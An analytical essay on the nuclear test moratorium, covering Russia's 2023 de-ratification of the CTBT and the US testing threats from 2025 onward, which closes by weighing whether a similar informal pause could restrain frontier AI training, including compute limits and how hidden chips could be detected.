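The Russian government says it wanted to be in the same position as the United States. The Foreign Ministry accused Washington of avoiding ratification for nearly a quarter of a century "under contrived pretexts" and said the imbalance could not go on forever. Andrey Baklitskiy, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, said in Connecticut Public's *Russia is scrapping its ratification of a key nuclear test ban* (2023) that "Russia wants to have everything the U.S. has."

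Parity does not explain why Russia acted in 2023, because Moscow had tolerated the imbalance in ratification since 2000. The Foreign Ministry partly conceded this when it called the imbalance impossible to maintain while the United States pursued a "profoundly hostile course".

Colonel Ted Richard, an American military lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that Russia's parity argument was a pretext and that Putin wanted to frighten Western governments out of supporting Ukraine. He notes that in 2023 Russia also suspended its participation in New START, announced that it was moving short-range nuclear weapons to Belarus and, while the law withdrawing ratification was going through parliament, let state television report a rehearsal of a massive nuclear strike. An opinion article in The Kyiv Independent, *Russia's move to de-ratify the nuclear test ban treaty signals Putin's aggravation*,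 similarly describes the law as an attempt to punish the West.

The two explanations are compatible, because a government can resent an unequal arrangement for years and then choose to end it during a crisis. The Berlin crisis played a similar part in Khrushchev's 1961 decision to resume testing.

Others feared that the law would clear the way for a test. Russian politicians and commentators had been calling for one since the invasion of Ukraine, as The Moscow Times' *Why Russia Deratifying Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Doesn't Mean Imminent Disaster* (2023) notes. But revoking the ratification did not make a test technically easier, and officials in Moscow said that their arsenal worked and did not need testing. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute commentary argued at the time that the step would not change Russia's incentives. Russia has not declared a test in the three years since,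 so that judgement looks sound.

Starchak (2023) argues in *Russia's Withdrawal From the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Is an Own Goal* that Moscow had nothing to gain. It didn't lose much either, which should worry people who rely on a norm against testing. Richard quotes Heather Williams of CSIS as saying that Russia's challenges to nuclear norms had brought "no significant costs for Moscow" and that Putin might expect a test to be no different. That inference goes further than the evidence, because governments that barely reacted to the withdrawal of ratification might react much more strongly to an explosion, particularly those in Asia and Africa that have avoided taking sides over Ukraine.

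### Can a state take back a ratification?

Russia could not have used the CTBT's withdrawal clause because the treaty is not in force. Koplow explains that the Vienna Convention also has no procedure for withdrawing ratification before a treaty takes effect. Its Article 18 allows a state that has ratified only one exception, for undue delay in entry into force, but Russia complained about American conduct instead.

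Custom offers some support for rescinding a ratification before a treaty takes effect. The UN Secretary-General, the depositary for most multilateral treaties, has occasionally allowed it even though no clause in the treaty provided for it. Koplow says that states have rarely tolerated this in practice, but concludes that international law accepts it. Before Russia, no state had rescinded its ratification of the CTBT.

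Koplow doubts that Russia also "unsigned" the treaty, partly because Putin said he wanted parity with the United States, which still has a signatory's duty not to test. The Foreign Ministry's notice supports Koplow's view. If he is right, the law has had almost no practical legal effect, because Russia's duty as a signatory is very similar to the duty it had after ratifying.

Russia's declared policy of answering an American test with its own conflicts with its duty under Article 18 not to defeat the treaty's purpose, because the article makes no exception for a country that tests second. Moscow could first end this duty by sending a letter to the United Nations, a step that would probably not deter a government that had already decided to test.

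### American policy before October 2025

The first Trump administration announced in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear weapons policy, that it would not seek ratification of the CTBT, but it kept the moratorium, as the Congressional Research Service notes. In May 2020 newspapers reported that officials had discussed carrying out a test. Some of them thought a test would help push Russia and China into a three-way arms control deal, but no test followed.

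President Biden also kept the moratorium and, unlike Trump, supported the treaty. In 2022 his administration directed the weapons laboratories to be ready to test within 36 months of an order. Putin's complaint in 2023 was accurate about the law, but the United States was, at least in public, following the same rule as Russia.

### "On an equal basis"

On 29 October 2025, Washington time, Trump posted that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". He cited other countries' testing programmes as the reason and said the process would begin immediately. Losey reports that the announcement surprised many nuclear specialists.

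Trump's statement was also hard to interpret. Putin had just announced tests of the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Both can carry nuclear warheads, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he hoped that someone had explained this correctly to Trump. In the United States, the Pentagon tests missiles, while the Energy Department is responsible for the warheads. The Deep Cuts Commission lists three possible meanings: full underground nuclear explosions, nuclear explosions with a very low yield, or more of the experiments that American laboratories already conduct without a nuclear explosion.

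Trump's officials gave different answers. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said on 31 October that testing was a responsible way to make sure the weapons worked properly. Two days later Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said that the tests would not be nuclear explosions and that people in Nevada need not worry about a mushroom cloud. Trump contradicted Wright in an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. "I don't want to be the only country that doesn't test," Trump said (The Washington Times, 2025). In January 2026 Brandon Williams, the head of the NNSA, said that the decision was the president's (Salem, 2026, *NNSA's Williams*).

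In February, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests, according to Schneider (2026), who favours testing, in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*. On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that the United States "will return to testing", though not to huge explosions in the atmosphere. The treaties of 1963 and 1974 already prohibit huge tests. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, took Yeaw to mean very small tests.

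This is now the most coherent official explanation, but it came more than three months after the post. In April 2025 the State Department had found "no new adherence issues" with other countries' moratoria, according to the Hoover Institution. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) points out that the laboratories had certified the arsenal only weeks before Trump's announcement. The State Department may have come up with the explanation afterward, for a post that had no clear meaning when Trump wrote it.

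Not all of the government has adopted that explanation either. In April 2026 Wright again stressed non-explosive tests to a House subcommittee, according to Exchange Monitor's *EnergySec stresses importance of NNSS and non-explosive tests* (2026). The Nevada tunnel experiment that September was also non-nuclear, Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

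### How soon, and at what cost

The United States aims to be able to conduct a nuclear test 24 to 36 months after a president orders one. President Clinton set that goal in 1993. The 2022 directive is based on testing a warhead from the existing stockpile using only limited instruments.

If Trump's October 2025 post was meant to order a nuclear explosion, and the laboratories need two to three years to prepare one, the first test would come between October 2027 and October 2028. The lack of a test by November 2026 is therefore weak evidence that he has dropped the idea.

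The United States could conduct a test with minimal instruments sooner than a fully instrumented one. Drew Walter, a Pentagon official, once said that such a test would take only months, according to Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada*. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that environmental, health and safety rules would cause more of the delay than the engineering, but the president can waive those rules by declaring a national emergency. A rushed test might demonstrate resolve, which is what Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation wants, but it would give designers much less data.

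Cost would not prevent the United States from conducting one test. Corey Hinderstein, a former senior official at the NNSA, told The Independent that even a simple test of one warhead in a shaft could cost more than $100 million. That is about 0.3 per cent of the $32.8 billion the agency requested for 2027. The NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since 2010 and instead keeps its staff in practice through subcritical and other experiments.

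### Congress and the argument at home

In December 2025 The Washington Times reported that the annual defence bill contained a new policy on underground nuclear tests and kept a ban on atmospheric ones. The Congressional Research Service, which updated its account of testing policy five days later, mentioned no such change and said it was unclear what policy would follow from Trump's announcement. Permission to test underground would have added little, because the 1992 ban lapsed once India tested in 1998.

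Members of both armed services committees asked about testing policy at hearings in April and May 2026. The Senate committee then told the NNSA to brief Congress on its readiness for a nuclear explosive test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The report's summary of the two committees' bills lists neither an order to test nor a ban on testing. The Senate bill would allow up to two new or modified nuclear weapons, which could matter more in the long run than the briefing because new designs could lead to demands for explosive tests.

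Nevada's Democrats promised to fight any test in their state, Gambrell reports in *Nevada Democrats promise to fight Trump's plan to restart nuclear tests*. In April 2026 one of them, Susie Lee, told Wright that unstable funding threatened projects at the Nevada site, including work on the underground complex that houses subcritical experiments. Those experiments are part of the reason the United States doesn't need to test, so underfunding them would eventually strengthen the case for testing.

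The Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. From January 2027, Democrats could try to block funding for a test, although a president might be able to pay for a cheap one out of existing funds.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, has made a newer argument for testing. He told a New York Times conference on 18 November 2026 that nobody knows how modern electronics would survive a nuclear blast, because the models date from a time when transistors were thousands of times larger. According to the conservative site Townhall, he said, "I am not confident my stuff can survive" (*Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear*, 2026).

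Luckey's worry is reasonable, and he has some standing to raise it because he builds such equipment. But the danger he stresses most, an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, is hard to study underground, and the 1963 treaty bars the United States from testing in space. Both defence bills would let the NNSA hire private companies to test how radiation affects equipment, which would address part of his concern without a nuclear explosion.

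### Putin asks for proposals

A week after Trump's post, Putin discussed it with his Security Council. Andrei Belousov, the defence minister, recommended that Russia immediately begin preparing for full-scale nuclear tests. He said the site on Novaya Zemlya was ready enough to carry them out promptly.

Many reports, including *Putin is urged to immediately begin preparations for "full-scale nuclear tests"*, from the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, said that Putin then ordered preparations. In the words Censor.NET quotes, however, he only told the ministries and intelligence agencies to gather information and submit "coordinated proposals on the possible start of preparations". In September 2026 Kommersant reported that the Defence Ministry and Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, had instructions to get the site ready just in case. It is unclear which account better describes what happened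 afterwards.

Belousov had an interest in describing the site as ready, but his claim is plausible. Satellite images had shown construction there and at the American and Chinese sites by 2023. If he was right, Russia could quickly follow an American test with its own, perhaps before the United States could conduct a second.

Russian diplomats have since repeated that Moscow will not test first. Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said in September 2026 that Russia still observed its moratorium, and called Trump's order a direct threat to it. In November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, told Kommersant that if the United States or another country tested, Russia would have to take "adequate" measures in response. The Spanish news agency EFE rendered this as adequate and proportionate, according to Comănescu. Ulyanov also said it would be too optimistic to rule out a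 return to testing.

His wording is broader than Putin's in February 2023, when only an American test would have freed Russia to test. Taken literally, "other states" would include North Korea. Moscow probably does not want to answer a North Korean test with its own, but the looser condition gives it more excuses to test.

### New York and Shenzhen

Governments missed two good opportunities in 2026 to reaffirm the moratorium together. NPT members held their review conference in New York in April and May. The American delegation tried to remove support for the CTBT from the final document, but most other states resisted. They kept a passage urging the nuclear powers to ratify the treaty and "adhere to national moratoriums against all nuclear test explosions", as Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

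The conference never adopted the document, because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), Kimball nonetheless called the passage on testing a bright spot. The passage is modest evidence for a norm against testing, because a large majority defended the moratorium against the country most openly threatening to end it, and that country gave way on this point.

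The American delegation also signed a joint statement with Britain and France in favour of better monitoring to keep the nuclear powers to a zero-yield standard. Three months earlier Yeaw, who gave the American opening speech in New York, had said his country would return to testing. The two positions are consistent only if the United States wants zero yield for everyone and sees its own tests as a way to achieve that. China's delegate said his country honoured its moratorium and warned of "grave consequences" if others resumed testing.

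Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three. Their declaration has four short points, on the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. According to Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they agreed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention nuclear testing.

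The declaration also sets no date for the dialogue. Trump's stated goal had been denuclearisation, according to *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports. China still refuses three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller.

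The three leaders could have renewed the moratorium in one sentence without giving up any weapons, and all three governments say that they are not testing. They may have left the sentence out only to keep the text short. But the American government has said for a year that it will return to testing "on an equal basis", and it could hardly have signed such a sentence without explaining what had happened to that promise.

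### Has the withdrawal changed what Russia does?

| | Before November 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Declared tests | None after 1990 | None |
| Stated policy | Test only if the United States tests first | Respond if the United States or other states test |
| Monitoring stations | Running, with the last one unfinished | All 32 complete and sending data |
| Work in Vienna | Member of the preparatory commission | Still a member |
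| Novaya Zemlya | Building work | The defence minister calls it ready for prompt tests |

There is little evidence that withdrawing ratification makes a state more likely to test or prepare to test. The main change in Russian behaviour, the discussion of full-scale tests, came two years after the law and a week after Trump's post. Belousov justified it by citing American weapons programmes and American withdrawals from treaties, not Russia's own legal status.

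The United States signed the treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, under presidents who supported it and others who did not. It kept its moratorium for most of that time and then threatened to end it, although its legal obligations had not changed. In both Russia and the United States, leaders' intentions and their beliefs about their rivals seem to have mattered more than the treaty's status.

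Russia's restraint since 2023 does not show that law is irrelevant, because if Koplow is right, that year's law left Russia's duty not to test intact. Stronger evidence of irrelevance would be a government that formally ended its signature and still did not test for years. Declared tests alone also cannot settle whether law restrains testing. The State Department has said that Russia probably conducted tests related to nuclear weapons between 1995 and 2018, and Russia had ratified the CTBT for most of that period. If any of those tests broke the zero-yield standard, ratification was not preventing very small tests even before Russia withdrew it.

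Still, the 2023 law removed one small obstacle to testing. A Russian president who wanted to test would no longer have to repudiate a treaty that his own parliament had approved, only a signature and a policy. Such commitments would not have stopped Khrushchev, but they might give a hesitant official an argument against testing.

### "We will test only if you do"

Russia's promise not to test first gives the United States a reason to hold back, because an American test would free Russia to test as well. As an invented example, suppose American officials value a test series at 3 units and expect Russian and Chinese tests in reply to do 5 units of harm. Testing would leave them 2 units worse off, so they refrain. Siegfried Hecker makes an argument of this form when he says that Russia and China would use a return to testing to catch up. The promise can work without inspectors or a treaty if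 each side believes that the other means what it says and would notice an explosion.

The calculation changes if American officials believe that Russia and China are already testing in secret, because much of the harm has then been done whatever the United States does. If open testing by its rivals would add only 1 unit of harm, the same test series leaves the United States 2 units better off. Accusations of cheating therefore provide an excuse to test and, for anyone who believes them, also remove much of the penalty that made restraint worthwhile.

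Countries could also disagree about who resumed testing first. The American promise to test "on an equal basis" depends on other countries testing, and the State Department says that Russia and China already have. Suppose the United States carried out a test with a yield of a few pounds or tons and announced that it was only matching them. Moscow, which denies having tested, would see this as the first nuclear test by a major power since 1996 and could respond "in kind", as the Foreign Ministry threatened in 2023. China, which has conducted fewer tests than either rival, would then see both testing openly. If China tested, India would have a reason to test again to settle its doubts about its hydrogen bomb, and Pakistan, which has answered an Indian test before, might do so again. Five countries could resume testing within a few years, with nearly all of them claiming to have kept their commitments.

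One country's test does not automatically lead another to resume testing, because leaders can choose to wait. The American test of April 1986 met Gorbachev's condition for ending his moratorium, but he did not test until the following February. Khrushchev was unwilling to wait and broke his 1959 pledge before anyone had met its condition.

Preparing to test makes it harder for governments to wait. None of these promises forbids them from digging shafts, moving equipment or shortening the time they need to test, and each government has treated the others' preparations as a warning. Ryabkov cited activity in Nevada in 2023, and Belousov wanted to begin preparing when the United States had only announced that it would test. The readier each side is, the sooner it can respond to a first test, and the less time there will be to establish what that test was.

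## Whether the test moratorium is a guide to restraint on AI

The major nuclear powers have refrained from declared tests for thirty years without a treaty in force, so their moratorium is a natural precedent for people who want governments to limit AI. Most of their proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Developers train such a model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model, known as inference, takes far fewer chips. The nuclear record is fairly encouraging about how restraint can begin informally and how institutions can grow around it. It is a poorer guide to whether restraint on AI would last, because breaches would be harder to detect and any limit on training would become ineffective as methods improved.

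### What an informal pause could offer

The 1958 moratorium began within eleven weeks of Eisenhower's offer. The CTBT took more than two years to negotiate and, thirty years later, still lacks the ratifications it needs to enter into force. If AI keeps advancing at anything like its recent pace, a treaty that took even five years could end up regulating systems nobody used any more. An informal pause could start with matching announcements and would not need the consent of the US Senate, where 34 votes can block a treaty. Governments could also revise it by announcement, whereas the CTBT cannot be amended until it is in force. Lipson counts speed and flexibility among the attractions of informal agreements, but also explains why they are easier to abandon.

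An informal pause can develop ways to verify compliance. The CTBTO built a worldwide monitoring network while its treaty had still not entered into force, and governments that had turned against the treaty kept supplying data. Supporters of a pause on AI could hope for a similar progression, starting with shared definitions and adding inspectors later.

Simon Cleobury applies this reasoning to military AI in his commentary for RSIS. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for over a decade and still disagree about whether they need a new treaty. AI also fits badly into agreements that ban a category of weapon because it is, in his words, "an enabler, not a weapon". National moratoria would let each government choose its own wording and avoid the argument over definitions. He concedes that differently worded promises would be weaker and would lead to disputes over their meaning.

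Cleobury's main example is human control of nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States committed to it in a 2022 working paper, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle when they met in Lima in November 2024. Cleobury treats both statements as forms of moratorium and would like all five recognised nuclear powers to make one together.

He does not discuss the training of frontier models, and his argument is harder to apply there. A president who promises to keep a human in charge of nuclear weapons gives up very little, since few leaders want to hand control of them to a machine. A country that promises to stop training better models could lose money and military advantage. Downs and colleagues would call the first promise shallow and the second deep, and they would expect the deep one to need enforcement.

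An AI pause might require legislation. Eisenhower could stop American tests because his own government carried them out, but private companies train most frontier models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without such a law for AI, a president could start a pause only if the companies cooperated or existing law already allowed the president to stop them.

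### A pause that nobody can check

The most direct objection is that a pause has no force if nobody can detect a breach. A government that kept its word would give up an advantage without knowing whether its rivals had done the same. Baker argues that weak monitoring makes violations more likely because cheats have less to fear, honest governments are tempted to cheat before their rivals do, and other countries are less able to stop a violation already under way. He assumes that each government would prefer to cheat, or would cooperate only if it trusted the others. The objection would be weaker if governments thought a forbidden model was too dangerous to build even if they were sure of building it first.

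The history of other weapons agreements mostly supports the objection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons about AI in five international arrangements, none of which is a test ban. They are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary forum on arms exports.

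The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty with no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. This suggests that a formal treaty is a poor substitute for being able to see what others are doing. Wasil and colleagues conclude that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification. But verification is not enough by itself, since Syria used chemical weapons even though the ban on them has inspectors.

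Two of their other cases complicate the claim that informal restraint adapts more easily. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decide by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of using that rule to block updates to the arrangement's lists of controlled exports. An informal arrangement can therefore get stuck, as a treaty can. On the other hand, when Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, it and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and missiles. Their restraint then relied on these promises, without the inspections that would have shown whether they were keeping them.

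Critics of the analogy also stress that people had seen what nuclear weapons do before anyone proposed to stop testing them. Castle Bravo contaminated fishermen and islanders, and fallout soon appeared in the public's milk. An AI pause would have to begin before the disaster its supporters fear, and many politicians doubt that such a disaster is possible. Companies and their customers would also lose something useful if AI stopped improving, whereas hydrogen bombs had no commercial market.

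### Six conditions compared

Six features of the nuclear case have helped restraint to last, or would help if they were stronger. AI shares only some of them.

| Condition | Nuclear testing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of a breach | Good for ordinary tests, poor for very small ones | Good for the largest data centres, poor for small or hidden ones |
| A stable line | Zero yield means the same thing every year | A limit on computing power permits more each year |
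| Gain from a breach | Modest for states with long test records | Possibly very large, but mostly a matter of forecasts |
| Number of actors | Nine nuclear-armed states | Two leading states and a small number of companies, with others not far behind |
| A reciprocal trigger | "We will test only if you do" | No event as distinct as an explosion |
| A standing monitoring body | The CTBTO, with 293 certified stations | None |

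### Finding the chips

Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away. An AI training run produces no comparable signal, so anyone looking for a secret one has to search for the chips and the buildings that house them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a computing site can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

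Paper records can help account for chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government was hiding it. They warn that their 10,000 figure for satellite detection rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

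How much this matters depends on how many chips a cheat needs. Scher and colleagues propose to ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. They calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, 100 would need about four months, 1,000 about 12 days and 10,000 little more than a day. A government could therefore break the ban with a site about a hundredth the size of the smallest that satellites reliably detect.

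The nuclear ban has a similar gap, because it prohibits explosions of any yield, but the international network can detect them everywhere only if they reach 500 tons. Governments have tolerated that gap partly because designers learn little from very small tests. Small hidden AI sites also have limited uses for now. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, and a site of that size is hard to hide. The gap in detecting AI sites becomes more dangerous as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

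Inspectors who found a data centre would also not know what its chips were doing. They would need to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use of existing models, probably by measuring power consumption and network traffic inside the building or by repeating some of the declared work. The dispute over the tremor near Lop Nur shows how hard a faint signal is to interpret, and an undeclared training run might not produce even a faint one.

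### A draft treaty with nuclear precedents

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group. They believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which they say might take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the agreement.

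| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of older models above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Report the code and data beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Training below 10^22 operations | Free |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Keep in declared, monitored sites |

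Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on chips would affect few private individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find all larger groups of chips and move them to declared sites.

The draft cites the 150-kiloton cap in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues argue that numbers prevent disputes over how to interpret vague language. The history of the cap only partly supports this. Washington and Moscow agreed on the number, but American officials suspected Soviet violations for years because they were misreading the seismic evidence. A limit of 10^24 operations would be just as clear, but inspectors could still disagree about how many operations a training run had used.

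The 1974 cap was also much less demanding than the proposed AI limit. It allowed most of the tests the two countries needed, while the AI limit is below the amount of computation developers have already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by then. For limits below existing levels, the draft cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and START I. The naval treaty is an awkward precedent, since Downs and colleagues use it as their example of a strict agreement whose parties cheated. START I is a better one, and it involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

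An earlier version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave a council of 15 countries the power to order inspections by majority vote. In the later version, the council starts with only the United States and China and acts by consensus. This matches the present balance of power in AI, but it seems to let either country block a council decision to inspect its own sites, which a suspected state cannot do under the CTBT.

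The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it, so it suggests building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

### A limit that moves

Suppose a model of a certain ability takes 10^24 operations to train today, and better methods cut this requirement by a factor *r* each year. After *n* years, training a model of the same ability takes 10^24 / *r*^*n* operations. If *r* is 3, the requirement is about 3.3 × 10^23 operations after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. If *r* is 6, it is about 4.6 × 10^21 after three years.

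The draft treaty would treat runs at these two rates differently. A run of 3.7 × 10^22 operations would no longer be banned, but its developer would still have to report it and get approval. A run of 4.6 × 10^21 operations would also be below the reporting limit. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that could legally remain undeclared, could finish this smaller run in under four days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after three years | Time until the run escapes reporting |
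|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1.1 years |

Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. In 2024 Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models and estimated that it halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3, so threefold is close to the central estimate and sixfold is near the upper end. Barnett reports published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also estimated how much more capable models become each year on a fixed amount of compute, and its estimates ranged sixteenfold, from 0.1 to 1.6 units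 a year on its scale of ability.

An average rate may also mislead, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A jump of that size could make a limit obsolete before officials noticed.

Some evidence suggests that a limit might weaken more slowly than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. If that is true of better methods in general, a ban on large runs would remove some of their benefit, and small hidden runs would catch up more slowly. But the argument depends partly on extrapolation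 from experiments, so basing a treaty on it would be risky.

A limit on yield does not weaken in this way because yield measures the result of a test, and a kiloton is the same amount of energy now as it was in 1974. Physics fixes the zero-yield standard, since a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. Training compute is an input, and officials would limit it only because they cannot limit a model's ability directly. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer a limit on what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training. A comparable nuclear treaty would limit the plutonium in a device while designers learned each year to get the same explosion from a third as much as the year before.

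The test ban has also lost some of its effect because weapons laboratories can now use computers and lasers to learn much of what once required an explosion, as India complained in 1996. But governments have not had to rewrite the rule, and a full-scale test would be as obvious a breach today as in 1996.

Governments could keep lowering an AI limit. The draft treaty would allow its director-general to change the limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests an expert panel that would lower the limit whenever a model reached a given test score with less compute than before. But each reduction would require inspectors to watch smaller groups of chips, which are the hardest to find. If the compute needed kept falling for long enough,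 ordinary home computers would become dangerous.

The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. This is more plausible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett warns that the ban would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

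Governments would also have to agree on how much computation to allow in training. Four proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. The CTBT's negotiators similarly disagreed over permitted yields and settled on zero. A limit of zero would not work for AI, because it would also outlaw training spam filters and medical software.

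### What a cheat could keep

The major powers continued to refrain from nuclear testing after India, Pakistan and North Korea tested, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive one breach. Scher and colleagues think such a ban could never be allowed to fail, because they expect a single superintelligent system to endanger everyone. Readers who doubt that one system would be so dangerous will find the nuclear comparison more reassuring.

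Even a less drastic breach could be hard to undo. Barnett notes that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can then run on a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a portable drive. A government that agreed to delete a forbidden model could not prove that it had destroyed every copy. A country caught testing a bomb also keeps what it has learned, but it still has to build the warheads.

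The evidence about what a government would gain by cheating on an AI agreement is mostly forecasts. In 1992, weapons laboratories could tell Congress which safety improvements they would lose without tests, but nobody can say what an AI model ten times larger than today's would do. Governments that disagreed about the danger of such a model would also disagree about how tempting it was to cheat. A leader who expected to lose control of the model would have little reason to build it, while one who dismissed the danger would expect economic and military gains.

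### Who has to hold back

The United States and China dominate frontier AI, so a pause could begin with fewer governments than the test moratorium needed, but others would have to join before long. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before another country's developers caught up. The United States could wait longer for other countries to stop nuclear testing, since France and China continued for more than three years after the last American explosion without coming close to the American total.

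AI does have one advantage here, which is that its chips depend on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies supply the special memory that the chips need. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory or, in an extreme case, halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this concentration to last for some years. It does not help governments find the millions of chips already sold, and more groups will be able to cheat as training requires fewer chips.

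### If you train, we train

Governments could copy Russia's promise to test only if others do by pledging to exceed a training limit only if a rival does. There is little evidence that this would work. Barnett says only that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and concludes that lasting restraint would need international verification. This explains why governments would want reciprocity but does not show that they could achieve it.

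A conditional promise of restraint works only if everyone can recognise the event that would end it. After the INF Treaty ended, Russia proposed a moratorium on the missiles the treaty had banned, and later said it would drop its own restraint if the United States went ahead with deployments in Europe and Asia, according to Cleobury. Other countries can see missiles arrive at a base. But a forbidden AI training run might be discovered only months after it finished, when a surprisingly good model appeared. The model's owner could then claim, perhaps truthfully, to have used better methods instead of more chips. A rival that waited for proof could fall far behind, so it would have a strong reason to resume training on suspicion alone.

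### Monitors before a treaty

No international body monitors AI training. The earlier draft treaty notes that the IAEA was already more than ten years old when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new duties. An AI treaty would have to create its own inspectorate unless governments set one up sooner.

Baker notes that countries can host sensors on their own territory without a treaty in force, as they have for the test ban. The CTBTO budgeted about $100 million for verification in 2020. Baker found no clear, prominent case in which a country had violated a test ban, although the 1979 Vela incident may have been one. This is a good record, but it is little guide to restraint on AI, because the network was built to detect explosions.

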